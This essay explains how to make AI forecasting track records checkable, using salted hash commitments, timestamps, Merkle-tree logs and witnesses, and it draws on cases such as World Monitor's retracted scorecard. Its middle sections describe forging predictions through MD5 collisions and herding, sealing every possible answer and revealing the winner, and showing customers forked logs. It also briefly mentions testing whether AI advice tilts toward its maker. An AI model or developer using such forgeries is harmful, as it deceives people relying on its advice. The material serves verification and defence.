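# Verifiable, timestamped track records as grounds for trusting AI advice

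## Why AI advice needs a record that others can check

A track record lists someone's past predictions or recommendations and what happened afterwards. Fund managers, weather services and racing tipsters have long offered one as a reason to trust their next call, and companies that sell AI forecasts now do the same. Buyers need this kind of evidence because they can't see the quality of advice when they receive it. A careful estimate of 7% looks the same as a careless one, and the event that would tell them apart may be months or decades away. Until then, most of what a buyer hears about the system's successes comes from the company that sells it.

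When buyers can't recognise honest sellers, those sellers lose business along with the dishonest ones. Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after buying it; car repair is the usual example. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets for such goods, with AI models playing both the experts who sell them and the customers. In one version, no customer ever approached an expert, even one whose prices left it nothing to gain by cheating.

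People seem less wary than those simulated customers. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, examined 153 accounts on Reddit in which people described using AI legal advice on real problems. A minority had compared several models' answers or asked other Reddit users before acting. Far more didn't mention any checking, and Owens and colleagues conclude that the advice persuaded people by its lawyerly form and reassuring tone. A Reddit post that doesn't mention checking is weak evidence that the user didn't check, though it's hard to see how most of these users could have checked.

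Forecasts are easier to check than car repairs because most outcomes eventually become public. A buyer with a long list of old forecasts can compare them with what happened. A single outcome isn't enough, since an event with a 7% chance does sometimes happen. The buyer also has to trust that the list is genuine, because the seller usually keeps it.

### Two claims from July 2026

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) relays claims from founders at two startups, Preseen and FutureSearch, and believes both. One founder said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. The other said their company was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio built so that its gains didn't depend on the market rising.

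That may well be right, but to check the Kalshi claim, a reader would need the full account history from the exchange, with every deposit, trade, price and date, and some assurance that the founder had no other accounts that lost all their money.

Luck is a weaker objection here than it looks. Going from $35 to $2 million multiplies the stake by about 57,000. If market prices are fair, no betting strategy gives a trader more than a one in 57,000 chance of doing that. Luck is therefore a plausible explanation only if tens of thousands of people were trying something similar, which they may have been. Many people trade on these exchanges, and CBS News, in *Betting companies cap winners, reward losers*, reported a study in which the top 1% of traders on Polymarket, a rival exchange, took more than three quarters of all gains.

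A bigger difficulty is that real profits can come from something other than good forecasting. In March 2026 Fortune carried an Associated Press report that the YouTuber MrBeast had fired a video editor with a "near-perfect" trading record on Kalshi, citing concerns about insider trading. Nobody has suggested anything similar about Preseen. But Alexander himself attributes part of such profits to speed, because an AI can search hundreds of small markets a week for mispriced contracts and trade on them before anyone else. The founder told him that the easy money on Kalshi was now gone. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, an announcement by the investor who led Preseen's seed round, Agarwal (2026) also credits the profit, roughly $1.9 million, to one of the founders, "before any of this was a company". Even a perfect account statement would therefore not show how much of the profit came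 from the system that Preseen's customers can now use.

The stock-market claim appears to rest on a portfolio described in FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*. On August 5, 2025, the company forecast the whole S&P 500 and built a paper portfolio, recording positions without buying anything. It bet on the shares that looked most undervalued and against those that looked most overvalued. FutureSearch reports that by May 2026 the portfolio had an annualized alpha (the return beyond what the market's movement explains) of 21%, or roughly 15% over the nine months. The 25% may reflect a later date or a different measure. A result of this size could be luck, as Alexander concedes. A reader would want to see the August 5 list of positions, evidence from outside the company that the list dates from that day, returns after trading costs, and a count of any other portfolios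 the company built but didn't write about.

FutureSearch published a more checkable record in *From Forecasts to a Portfolio*, dated February 26, 2026. It used its forecasts for 153 Kalshi markets to pick 24 positions for a simulated $100,000 portfolio. For each position, it listed the question, the market price, its own forecast, the amount invested and how much of the order the exchange's real order book could have filled. For example, its system gave a 10% chance that the US would take control of any part of Greenland before January 2027, when the market price was 41%. Anyone can score that forecast once the date has passed. On average, only about 43% of an order could have been filled, which a percentage return alone would not have shown. However, no real money was traded, and the company can edit the table because it is on its own website.

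### Terms

Alexander also tried FutureSearch's forecaster on a question about a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. That trial illustrates most of the terms needed here.

- An *advisory system* is an AI system, with its model, instructions and tools, whose predictions or recommendations people use to decide. FutureSearch's forecaster is one. The *developer* is whoever builds or sells the system and gains from a good record, in this case FutureSearch.
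- A *prediction* is a claim about an event that will turn out true or false, usually with a probability. The system gave a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040.
- A *recommendation* is advice to do something. "Give your money to a different charity" would be one.
- *Settlement* means deciding what actually happened, so that someone can score the predictions. In 2040 somebody would have to establish whether infections had in fact halved.
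- *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated system gives 70%, about 70% happen.

It is often hard to settle whether a forecast came true. One reason the system gave for its low probability was that the US has no routine count of colds across the population, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate.

### Four questions to ask of a record

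Most of what can go wrong with a track record falls under one of four questions.

1. Did the system make the prediction before the outcome?
2. Is anything missing?
3. Was the prediction better than a cheap alternative?
4. Does the record bear on the system and the question at hand?

An AI service can intend to report its record honestly and still get it wrong. World Monitor publishes AI forecasts on geopolitics and economics, and in July 2026 its founder released a scorecard of its predictions in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026). Habib promised not to edit anything after the fact or quietly drop misses, and included unflattering results alongside the good ones. In October Habib added a notice that an audit had found the figures unreliable. World Monitor had scored some forecasts on a later probability than the one it first published, counted some more than once, and recorded some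 outcomes without reading the data that decided them.

Swapping in a new probability after publication lets the forecaster use news that wasn't available when the original forecast was made. In the extreme case, the outcome is already known and the forecaster is just reporting it. Dates that only the developer controls can't rule this out.

Completeness is harder to judge, because readers can't see what was left out. Agarwal lists Preseen as finishing first of 164 entrants in a fall 2025 contest and third of 1,283 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and bots answer the same questions. "Preseen publishes its scores, and other people keep them," according to the announcement. Metaculus, the site that runs the Cup, sets the questions and does the scoring, so these results are far better evidence than the Kalshi story. But the list omits the summer Cup, which was still running when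 Alexander reported Preseen's bot in 40th place four weeks earlier. Leaving out an unfinished contest is defensible, but a reader who saw only the list would still form too high an opinion of the bot. Vague forecasts can also leave a record incomplete. In World Monitor's July figures, 92 of the 124 forecasts that had come due went unscored because their wording was too vague to judge.

Alexander points out that "it gets 85% of questions right" means nothing without knowing how hard the questions were. A system that predicts sunrise every day scores 100%. The useful comparison is with a forecast the user could have had for little or nothing, such as a market price or the long-run average. FutureSearch's cold forecast cost $8 in credits, while a price on Kalshi is free to read. World Monitor made this comparison on three questions and the market did better, though three questions from a withdrawn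 scorecard are weak evidence.

Even a sound track record may not be relevant to the advice being given. FutureSearch no longer actively updates the tool behind its stock portfolio, so the portfolio's returns come from a different product than the forecaster Alexander tried. A long run of good forecasts about elections and interest rates a few months ahead gives only indirect support to a 7% forecast about colds in 2040.

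### A proposal for tracking reliability

*Design Sketches* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, outlines a tool that would build such records automatically, though mainly for people and institutions. Its "reliability tracking" section describes a browser widget that rates public figures on their past statements. Forethought argues that pundits, politicians and chief executives now face few consequences for being wrong because nobody remembers what they predicted.

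The tool would collect a person's public statements, pick out and date specific claims, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events and the promises against what the person did. Users would see a separate rating for each kind of claim and could check how the tool reached it. They might learn that someone is reliable on one topic and regularly overpromises on another.

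Forethought considers this more or less feasible already and mentions early prototypes. Checking one claim might take thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies price text), and a meaningful record might need anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. The estimated cost for one person's record ranges from cents to hundreds of dollars. That is too much for each reader to pay separately but cheap if many readers share the result.

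Besides the costs, Forethought lists several difficulties with scoring people's statements. Many statements are vague, so it suggests scoring each plausible reading and taking a weighted average. On controversial subjects people disagree about what happened, so users might choose which sources to trust. People who know that a tool is scoring them may delete statements that have aged badly, or say only dull and obvious things. Forethought would therefore keep separate counts of who deletes statements and who makes interesting claims. The tool's makers would also need to avoid lawsuits, and unreliable public figures are likely to attack the ratings or set up rival ones.

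A developer can make its AI system answer in a fixed format, with a probability and a date, which removes much of the vagueness that makes advice hard to check. Reconstructing the record afterwards is much harder for AI advice than for public statements. A politician's promise survives in newspapers and other people's recordings, so deleting it leaves traces. But an AI system gives most of its advice in private, to one user at a time, and often only the developer holds the complete log, so an outsider has almost nothing to work from. The record therefore has to be protected against deletion from the moment the system gives the advice.

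### What benchmarks and explanations add

Developers already offer two other reasons to trust a system: its test scores and its own account of its reasoning. Both are available now, which is a great advantage.

Most forecasting benchmarks are backtests, which pose questions about events that have already happened and ask the system to answer as if from an earlier date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call live questions the gold standard but accept that waiting months or years for answers is impractical for anyone comparing new models. Backtests give a score immediately, can cover thousands of questions, and test every system on the same ones, but they can leak the answers. Suppose a system is asked, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If it knows it is being graded in 2025, it can infer that the answer must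 be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not yet be confirmed. Search tools can also leak answers, because web pages are sometimes updated without a new date.

The training data may also contain the outcome. Zhang and Stadie (2026) proved in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that backtest scores alone can't separate memory from skill. The usual check compares a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training. When they ran that kind of comparison on five leading models using only events from after training, four looked contaminated even though they couldn't have memorised the outcomes. Models know more about the period just before their training ends, which produces the same pattern. To separate memory from skill, an auditor needs evidence from outside the test, such as a reliable cutoff date or a second model known to be uncontaminated.

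A reliably dated prediction about a future event avoids this problem. Results on such predictions can also be less flattering. In November 2026, FutureSearch ranked first on its own benchmark of 2,386 past questions, and had published several careful checks for leakage. Its best entry ranked 19th of 506 on the tournament leaderboard of ForecastBench, which an outside institute runs on live questions. The two ranks don't contradict each other, because the questions and competitors differ, but a buyer would probably want to know both. FutureSearch itself warns that even rigorous backtesting doesn't guarantee real-world accuracy.

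Benchmarks can test for things that a list of outcomes never shows. Forethought proposes a separate set of tests for AI systems. One would swap the company named in an otherwise identical scenario and check whether the answer shifts in favour of the system's maker. But general test scores are a poor guide to the quality of advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts judged answers to people's questions about well-being, and the older model GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

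Explanations let a user examine a particular piece of advice before acting on it, which an average over past cases cannot do. FutureSearch's system gave four reasons for its 7% estimate, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the project's tight timetable, and cited 212 sources. A virologist could check that reasoning for mistakes today. But for most users, explanations may mainly provide reassurance. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), raters' average confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 without explanations to 3.90 with the fullest ones. The fullest explanations also brought confidence slightly closer in line with accuracy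 overall, but the link remained very weak. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the style of explanation substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

Until 2040, people judging forecasts on the cold question will have little except the reasons given for them. Alexander sensibly asked others for their estimates. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is mildly encouraging, but forecasters who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake.

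## Proving that a prediction was made before the outcome

In the 17th century, scientists who wanted credit for a discovery but weren't ready to announce it sometimes published it as an anagram. In 1610 Galileo sent out a string of 37 letters that rearrange into *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, "I have observed the highest planet to be triple". He meant Saturn, whose rings looked through his telescope like two smaller bodies beside the planet. Robert Hooke published *ceiiinosssttuv* in 1676 and gave the solution two years later: *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", the rule about springs now called Hooke's law.

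A company that sells AI forecasts may also want to keep a forecast private for now and prove later that it had already made it. It needs a *commitment*, a published value that fixes a hidden message so that the author can reveal the message later but not change it.

Anagrams are poor proof of an earlier claim. The astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to solve Galileo's anagram and arrived at a Latin sentence about two moons of Mars, using the same 37 letters. Mars does have two moons, though nobody saw them until 1877. If Galileo had discovered those moons instead, the same string would have been equally good proof. Cryptographers would say that his anagram wasn't *binding*, because he could have revealed more than one message from it. A good commitment must also be *hiding*, which means readers can't work out the message before the author reveals it.

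### Committing to a forecast with a hash

Modern commitments use a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "abc" begins ba7816bf, and changing one letter gives an entirely different result. Computing a hash takes an instant, but recovering the file from its hash requires guessing the contents and hashing each guess to see if it matches.

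Readers can easily guess a hashed message when there are few possibilities. If a developer publishes the hash of "YES" or "NO", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. A probability is hardly safer, because readers who know the wording of the question have only 101 files to try if the developer forecasts in whole percentages. Adding the minute of the forecast raises that to about 145,000 for any given day, which a laptop can check in under a second.

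Developers can prevent this with a *salt*, random characters that they add to the message before hashing, so that nobody can guess its content from the hash. The commitment is then

c = H(salt, message)

where H is the hash function. The developer publishes c, keeps the salt and the message secret, and later reveals both. With a salt of 128 random bits, a reader would have to try up to 2^128 salts for each possible message.

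FutureSearch could have sealed its forecast on Greenland this way. The file might have looked like this, with an invented settlement rule, time, version and salt:

```
Question: Will the US take control of any part of Greenland
          before January 1, 2027?
Settles by: the outcome of the Kalshi market on this question
Probability: 10%
Forecast made: 2026-02-26 14:05 UTC
System: forecaster 3.2, instructions file 17, web search on
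Salt: 9f2c71e0b85d4a36c1e7520fa84bd613
```

FutureSearch would hash the file, publish the resulting 64-character hash and obtain outside evidence of the date. In January 2027 it would publish the file itself. Anyone could then download the file, hash it with a free program, compare the result with the published hash and check the evidence of the date. This would take a few minutes and wouldn't require FutureSearch's permission.

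One extra space changes the hash, so the company should release the original file rather than paste its text into a web page. If the company loses the salt, it can no longer prove that the forecast matches the hash. The settlement line stops it from choosing a convenient definition of "control" once the outcome is known. The system line records which model the company says wrote the forecast, but the hash doesn't prove that this is true.

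### Where the date comes from

A *timestamp* is evidence from outside the developer's control that a file existed by a certain time. The time written inside the file doesn't count, because the developer typed it. The simplest way to get a timestamp is to post the file's hash somewhere public. In *Sealed Predictions*, George quotes a user of the forum LessWrong who posted a hash of a prediction in January 2011 so that the prediction wouldn't look obvious in hindsight. Readers then have to trust the people who run the forum not to alter old posts or their dates.

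A time-stamping authority is a company or public body that provides such dates as a service, usually under a 2001 internet standard called RFC 3161. The developer sends in the hash, and the authority adds the time, signs both digitally and returns the result as a small file called a token. The authority never sees the forecast. The time is typically accurate to about a second, and the token format has a field for the margin of error. But users must trust the authority to keep accurate time, act honestly and protect its signing key, since anyone who steals the key can sign backdated tokens.

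Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to remove most of the need to trust a timestamping service. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), they suggested that each certificate include a hash of the one before it. A service that inserted a backdated document would then have to redo every later certificate, but its other customers already hold those. In 1995, their company, Surety, began printing a hash covering each week's certificates in the New York Times classifieds. Anyone with an old newspaper could check Surety's records without trusting Surety. The newspaper shows the date only to within a week, so anyone who wants a more exact time has to rely on the service's clock.

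OpenTimestamps, which the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd released in 2016, uses Bitcoin's public ledger in place of the newspaper. A server collects hashes from many users, joins them in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It then puts that hash into a Bitcoin transaction. Each user keeps the hashes needed to recompute the final hash from their own file, about 20 if a million people shared the transaction. Because many users share each transaction, the service is cheap enough to run that it charges them nothing.

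Users of OpenTimestamps don't have to trust the server about the date. Backdating a file would mean rewriting an old block of Bitcoin's ledger and outpacing all the computing work that miners have done since, so users depend on the miners as a group. The timestamp is approximate because miners set the time on each block themselves, Bitcoin's rules tolerate errors of an hour or two, and a transaction may wait hours for a place in a block. It is safest to treat the timestamp as a date without a time of day.

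Knowing the date of a forecast is enough for the Greenland question, but not for this afternoon's interest-rate decision, because someone writing an hour later might already know the result. For forecasts like that, the developer needs a token from a timestamping authority, and can add an OpenTimestamps proof in case the authority is dishonest.

All of these methods show the latest date a file could have been created. World Monitor mistakenly scored some forecasts on a later probability, which would have been easy to spot if each version had carried a timestamp. But a timestamp doesn't show who wrote a file, since anyone can timestamp someone else's work. It also doesn't show that the file was the only one, so a developer could commit to several answers and reveal only the one that came true.

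### Faking a prediction with a weak hash function

A developer who can find two files with the same hash can fake a prediction with a single commitment. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) describes a self-styled prophet who places an advertisement in the New York Times early in 2006. The advertisement contains a hash of his predictions, including the closing price of every S&P 500 stock on the last business day of the year. He uses MD5, an older hash function with a 128-bit output. After the year ends, he publishes a message that starts with the correct prices, continues with vague prophecies and has the published hash. Kelsey and Kohno showed that he could do this without knowing anything about the prices in advance.

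Their attack exploits the fact that MD5, SHA-256 and similar functions process a file one block at a time. Each block produces an intermediate value that depends only on that block and the previous value. If two files reach the same intermediate value after the same number of blocks and continue identically, they end with the same hash.

1. He takes a huge number of intermediate values, about 2^41 (two trillion) for a 128-bit hash. He searches for blocks that bring these values together in pairs, then does the same with the results, until every path leads to one final value. He publishes that value as his hash.
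2. He waits for the closing prices and writes them at the start of his message.
3. He tries one possible next block after another until the intermediate value matches one of the two trillion he prepared.
4. He adds the stored blocks that lead from there to the published hash.

For a 128-bit hash, this takes about 2^87 computations. In slides and a draft from the previous year, Kelsey and Kohno (2005) split the work roughly equally before and after the event. The added blocks total only 2,688 bytes. They can read as ordinary English because the prophet can draft text with many interchangeable phrases and use the search to choose among them, which is why the vague prophecies come at the end.

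Bitcoin's miners together computed roughly 10^21 hashes a second in 2025, so they would need about two days to compute 2^87 (about 1.5 × 10^26) hashes. A startup couldn't afford that much computation, but a government might.

Faking an AI forecast would take less work than faking 500 stock prices, because a forecast usually has only a few possible answers. If the attacker can list them all beforehand, he can build his structure from those answers and skip the search afterwards. Kelsey and Kohno give the example of predicting a terrorist attack, with 256 possible places, 2,048 days and 32 descriptions. Covering all 17 million combinations would take about 2^77 computations. A list of yes-or-no questions, such as which celebrities will marry this year, would take about 2^65 computations per question. A fake file of 100 perfect yes-or-no forecasts would take only about 100 times as much computation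 as a single one. A fixed answer format makes advice easier to score, but with a weak hash function it also makes the record easier to forge.

These figures apply to an attacker who has to search by brute force. MD5 also has flaws that let an attacker succeed with far less computation. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) demonstrated this in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. On November 30, 2007, they announced that they had correctly predicted the winner with a Sony PlayStation 3, and published the MD5 hash of their prediction. Further down the same page, they explained that they had made twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner and all with that hash.

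The method builds on a 2004 breakthrough by the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors, who found the first *collisions* in MD5, meaning pairs of different files with the same hash. Wang's pairs consisted mostly of random-looking characters. Stevens and colleagues could start from any two documents and calculate data that made their hashes equal. They hid the data in an invisible image inside each PDF. Joining twelve files took eleven collisions, and each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC. They had in fact begun with eight candidates and added four more, without redoing any work, when the announcement of the Nobel Peace Prize made them think again about the field. (Al Gore, one of that year's winners, is among the twelve.)

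Inspecting the revealed file wouldn't have exposed them, since each file contains only one candidate's name, even when examined bit by bit. A digital signature wouldn't have helped either, because they signed the shared hash and the signature is valid for all twelve files. A time-stamping authority's token would also be valid for all twelve, because the authority signs only the hash it receives. A salt doesn't protect against the person who chooses it, and its random-looking characters may even be a convenient place to hide colliding data.

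Their scheme did have one weakness, which they acknowledged: a thirteenth candidate could have won. With a yes-or-no question, two files cover every outcome.

### How safe SHA-256 is

SHA-256 also processes files in blocks, so herding would work on it in principle, but its hash is long enough to make the attack impractical. Kelsey and Kohno estimate that the basic attack would take 2^172 computations. A developer who only wants to choose later between "1%" and "99%" needs a single collision, which takes about 2^128 computations. At their 2025 rate, Bitcoin's miners would need around 11 billion years to do that many.

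A shortcut like the one Wang found for MD5 remains possible, but nobody has published one for the full SHA-256 function. In 2024, the cryptographers Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu and Gaoli Wang presented a practical collision for a version cut down to 31 of its 64 steps, which still left a wide margin.

Artificial intelligence might narrow it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name any algorithm or mention hash functions, so their statement isn't evidence either way about whether the weaknesses extend to SHA-256. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that the US government hadn't identified the vulnerable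 standards either.

The best available clue is an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published that same week. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the advisory's list of algorithms that organisations should look for in their systems. The list includes most elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics behind many digital signatures, but not RSA, an older signature method. Valsorda infers that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advisory in much the same way in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). We can infer little from the absence of hash functions, because the list covers only signatures, certificates and key exchange.

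If Valsorda is right, some timestamps are more vulnerable than the hashes they protect. A time-stamping authority signs its tokens, so someone who could break its elliptic curve could issue tokens with any date. Tokens signed with RSA look safer for now, though Valsorda regards RSA as a stopgap on the way to newer methods. OpenTimestamps is in a better position. Bitcoin uses a 256-bit elliptic curve to authorise payments, so a forger might be able to steal coins, but the age of an old block depends on the miners' accumulated work, which uses SHA-256.

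### Keeping old proofs valid

The forecast about colds can't be settled until 2040, so a proof of its date would have to last 14 years. Researchers found collisions in the hash function MD5 12 years after its publication. Its successor, SHA-1, lasted 22 years before researchers found a collision in 2017. Stevens and colleagues had written in 2007 that collisions would "most probably" be found in SHA-1 too.

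A new collision attack doesn't necessarily invalidate old commitments. The LessWrong user's 2011 prediction used SHA-1, so cheating would have required creating two predictions with the same hash at the time, six years before anybody published a SHA-1 collision. If the date of the post is genuine, the hash is still decent evidence. It would be much worse if someone could create a new file that matched an old hash, but nobody can do this in practice, even for MD5. Forged signatures would be just as damaging, because readers could no longer tell a real 2026 token from one made later.

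The remedy is to get a new timestamp before the old method fails. Dave Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described how to do this in 1993. The owner combines the original file with its existing proof, hashes the bundle with a stronger function and has the result timestamped. Suppose a developer does this in 2027 for a forecast from 2026, and someone breaks the original signature method in 2032. A reader in 2040 can still trust the 2026 date, because the new timestamp shows that the old one existed in 2027, when nobody could have forged it.

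The new hash has to cover the file itself. If the developer timestamps only the old hash, the link between that hash and the forecast still depends on the weak function. Renewing late doesn't work either, since a renewal in 2033 would show only that the bundle existed by 2033, a year after forgery became possible. While a forecast remains secret, only the developer can renew its proof, because nobody else has the file. Buyers who expect to rely on a long-lived record should probably ask whether anyone is responsible for renewing the proofs.

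### Opening a forecast without its author's help

There are good reasons to keep some predictions secret. Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, for example when a predicted bank run sends depositors to the bank. George adds that publication gives information away, which matters to anyone who trades on forecasts or sells them. Advice to individuals may also contain private facts about their health or finances.

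With an ordinary hash commitment, the author decides whether to reveal the forecast. A developer can therefore publish the file if the forecast turns out to be right and withhold it otherwise.

George, a pseudonymous AI developer, built a web app that takes this decision away. A user enters a public teaser, a secret claim and a reveal date. The service publishes a salted SHA-256 hash, then encrypts and stores the claim. On the chosen date it decrypts the claim, checks it against the hash, and publishes it with the salt. Users can't edit or delete what they have sealed, so they can't make many similar claims and remove the wrong ones.

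Users have to trust George, who acknowledges that he can decrypt claims early. The server also receives each claim unencrypted, as does an outside content-moderation service. A cautious user could at least timestamp the hash elsewhere, so that the date doesn't depend on George's database.

*Time-lock encryption* is meant to do the same job without an operator who can read the message. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed an early version in 1996. They locked the message behind a long chain of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed it up. Setting such a lock to open on a particular date is difficult. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019, after running the calculations for about three and a half years on an ordinary PC.

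A newer method locks a forecast until a set time. A group of companies, universities and other organisations runs drand, a network that publishes a fresh random value every three seconds. Each value is a joint digital signature on the current round's number, and the members can produce it only if enough of them take part. With a tool called tlock, which appeared in 2023, a developer can encrypt a forecast so that the signature for a chosen future round decrypts it. Once drand publishes that signature, anyone can read the forecast, whether or not it makes the developer look good. If the developer had sealed both "YES" and "NO", both would become readable.

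Users of tlock have to trust that the members won't secretly combine their shares to make a key early, and that drand will still be running on the day. That is reasonable for a forecast about next spring, but much less so for one about 2040. George considered this kind of encryption too immature to use, and the NSA's advisory supports that caution. Its list includes pairing-based cryptography, which tlock relies on, and Valsorda mentions drand's curve, BLS12-381, as one of the 256-bit kind that he suspects. If he is right, a well-equipped attacker might be able to calculate future keys and read sealed forecasts early. The attacker still couldn't change them, provided the developer had also published and timestamped a salted SHA-256 hash of each one.

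## Keeping a log from which nothing can be dropped

A timestamp doesn't stop a developer from making every possible prediction. A developer who wants a perfect record on ten yes-or-no questions can fill in the answer sheet in all 1,024 (2^10) possible ways, salt and hash each sheet, and timestamp every hash for free with OpenTimestamps. Once all ten outcomes are public, the developer reveals the sheet with ten correct answers and deletes the other 1,023. The hash matches and the timestamp is genuine, but the record is no evidence of skill because one of the sheets was certain to be correct.

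To guarantee a perfect record on k yes-or-no questions, the developer needs 2^k sheets, or about a million for 20 questions. A slightly imperfect record takes far fewer. With ten questions, 128 well-chosen sheets guarantee that at least one has nine or more correct answers. (A standard error-correcting code provides 16 sheets for the first seven questions, at least one of which will have no more than one mistake. The developer combines each of these with all eight possible sets of answers to the other three questions.) If buyers let the developer commit to each answer separately, it can guarantee a perfect record on the ten questions with only 20 hashes, a "yes" and a "no" for each question.

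A forecaster can seal many different predictions and later reveal only the ones that come true. In the LessWrong discussion *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, one participant advised forecasters to make sure people know they haven't done this. Another pointed out that it also works on paper, since someone can mail themselves ten letters with ten different predictions, then burn the ones that don't come true.

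Buyers therefore need to know how many predictions the developer made, as well as when. An *append-only log* helps with this. The developer can add entries to it, but nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed.

### How an append-only log works

The simplest such log is a numbered list in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If the developer changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. But the chain doesn't protect the end of the list. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes such a log for a system that screens AI agents' genetic designs, notes that a valid chain is still valid after entries are cut from its end. If the last ten entries were missing, no one could tell from the log unless someone outside the company had kept the latest hash and the number of entries.

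A chain is also slow to check, because verifying an early entry requires every later one. Larger logs therefore use a *Merkle tree*, the same pairwise hashing that OpenTimestamps uses.

1. The developer hashes each numbered entry and combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, remains.
2. It signs the root together with the date and the number of entries, and publishes the result. Anyone who saves this has a fingerprint of the whole log.
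3. To show that a forecast is in the log, the developer supplies an *inclusion proof*. In a log of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 has three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. A reader hashes entry 3, combines it with the three hashes in the right order and checks that the result equals the signed root.
4. To show that the log has only grown, the developer supplies a *consistency proof*. Suppose the log had four entries last week and has eight now. Last week's root covers entries 1 to 4, so it should be the left half of today's tree. The developer supplies the hash of the right half, and the reader joins the two and should get today's root. If the developer had changed any of the first four entries, no hash it could find would make this work.

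An inclusion proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Consistency proofs also stay short. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof.

The best working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. In each certificate, a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing the logs, which use Merkle trees, so that website owners could look for certificates they hadn't requested. In 2015, the logs helped Google discover that the security company Symantec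 had issued unauthorised certificates for google.com.

Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that don't come with signed receipts from public logs, which makes it pointless for certificate authorities to leave awkward certificates out of the logs. Buyers of AI advice could similarly give a developer no credit for a forecast without a log receipt from when it was made. The developer could still log all 1,024 answer sheets, but it could no longer hide how many entries it had made.

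### When different people see different logs

A developer could also keep two logs. Entry 12 gives a 90% chance that the central bank will cut interest rates in one log, and a 10% chance in the other. The developer shows one log to half of its potential customers and the other log to the rest. Each log passes every inclusion and consistency check, because the developer has only added entries to it. After the bank's decision, half of the customers have a log that appears to show a good forecast.

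Readers can catch a fork, in which a log splits into two versions, only by comparing roots. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) demonstrated this with a logging system for AI agents, by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught nine out of ten edits and deletions, missing only changes to the final entry. Adding Merkle trees caught all of them, but neither method caught any of the ten forks. The system caught every fork once it also published the original log's roots on a public blockchain, a step called *anchoring*. These results follow almost automatically from the design, but they show which kinds of tampering each part detects.

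Another solution is to appoint *witnesses*, outside organisations that each remember the last root they saw. When the developer publishes a new root, each witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Witnesses don't need to read any forecasts. Readers then ignore roots that too few witnesses have signed. If there are five witnesses and readers insist on four signatures, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest and sign both.

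A blockchain can replace the witnesses because everyone sees the same ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries, with one root for every 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost chain built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. But readers must know which account is the developer's official one, or the developer could anchor a second log from another account.

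### What the rules have to add

Witnesses would perfectly preserve all 1,024 answer sheets, but they would also preserve a log from which the developer had left out its embarrassing forecasts from the start. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separates integrity (nobody has changed the entries) from completeness (everything that happened has an entry), and warns that "no field reveals an event that was never written". Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder doesn't aim for completeness. *Mandato* (2026) states that an auditor of a similar log can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator", but that can only be true of entries that reached the log.

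For forecasts, completeness is easiest to ensure when someone other than the developer fixes the list of questions in advance. The developer gets one forecast per question, so it cannot file 1,024 answer sheets, and any missing forecast is obvious. If developers may update their forecasts, the rules need to state beforehand which version counts, to avoid World Monitor's mistake.

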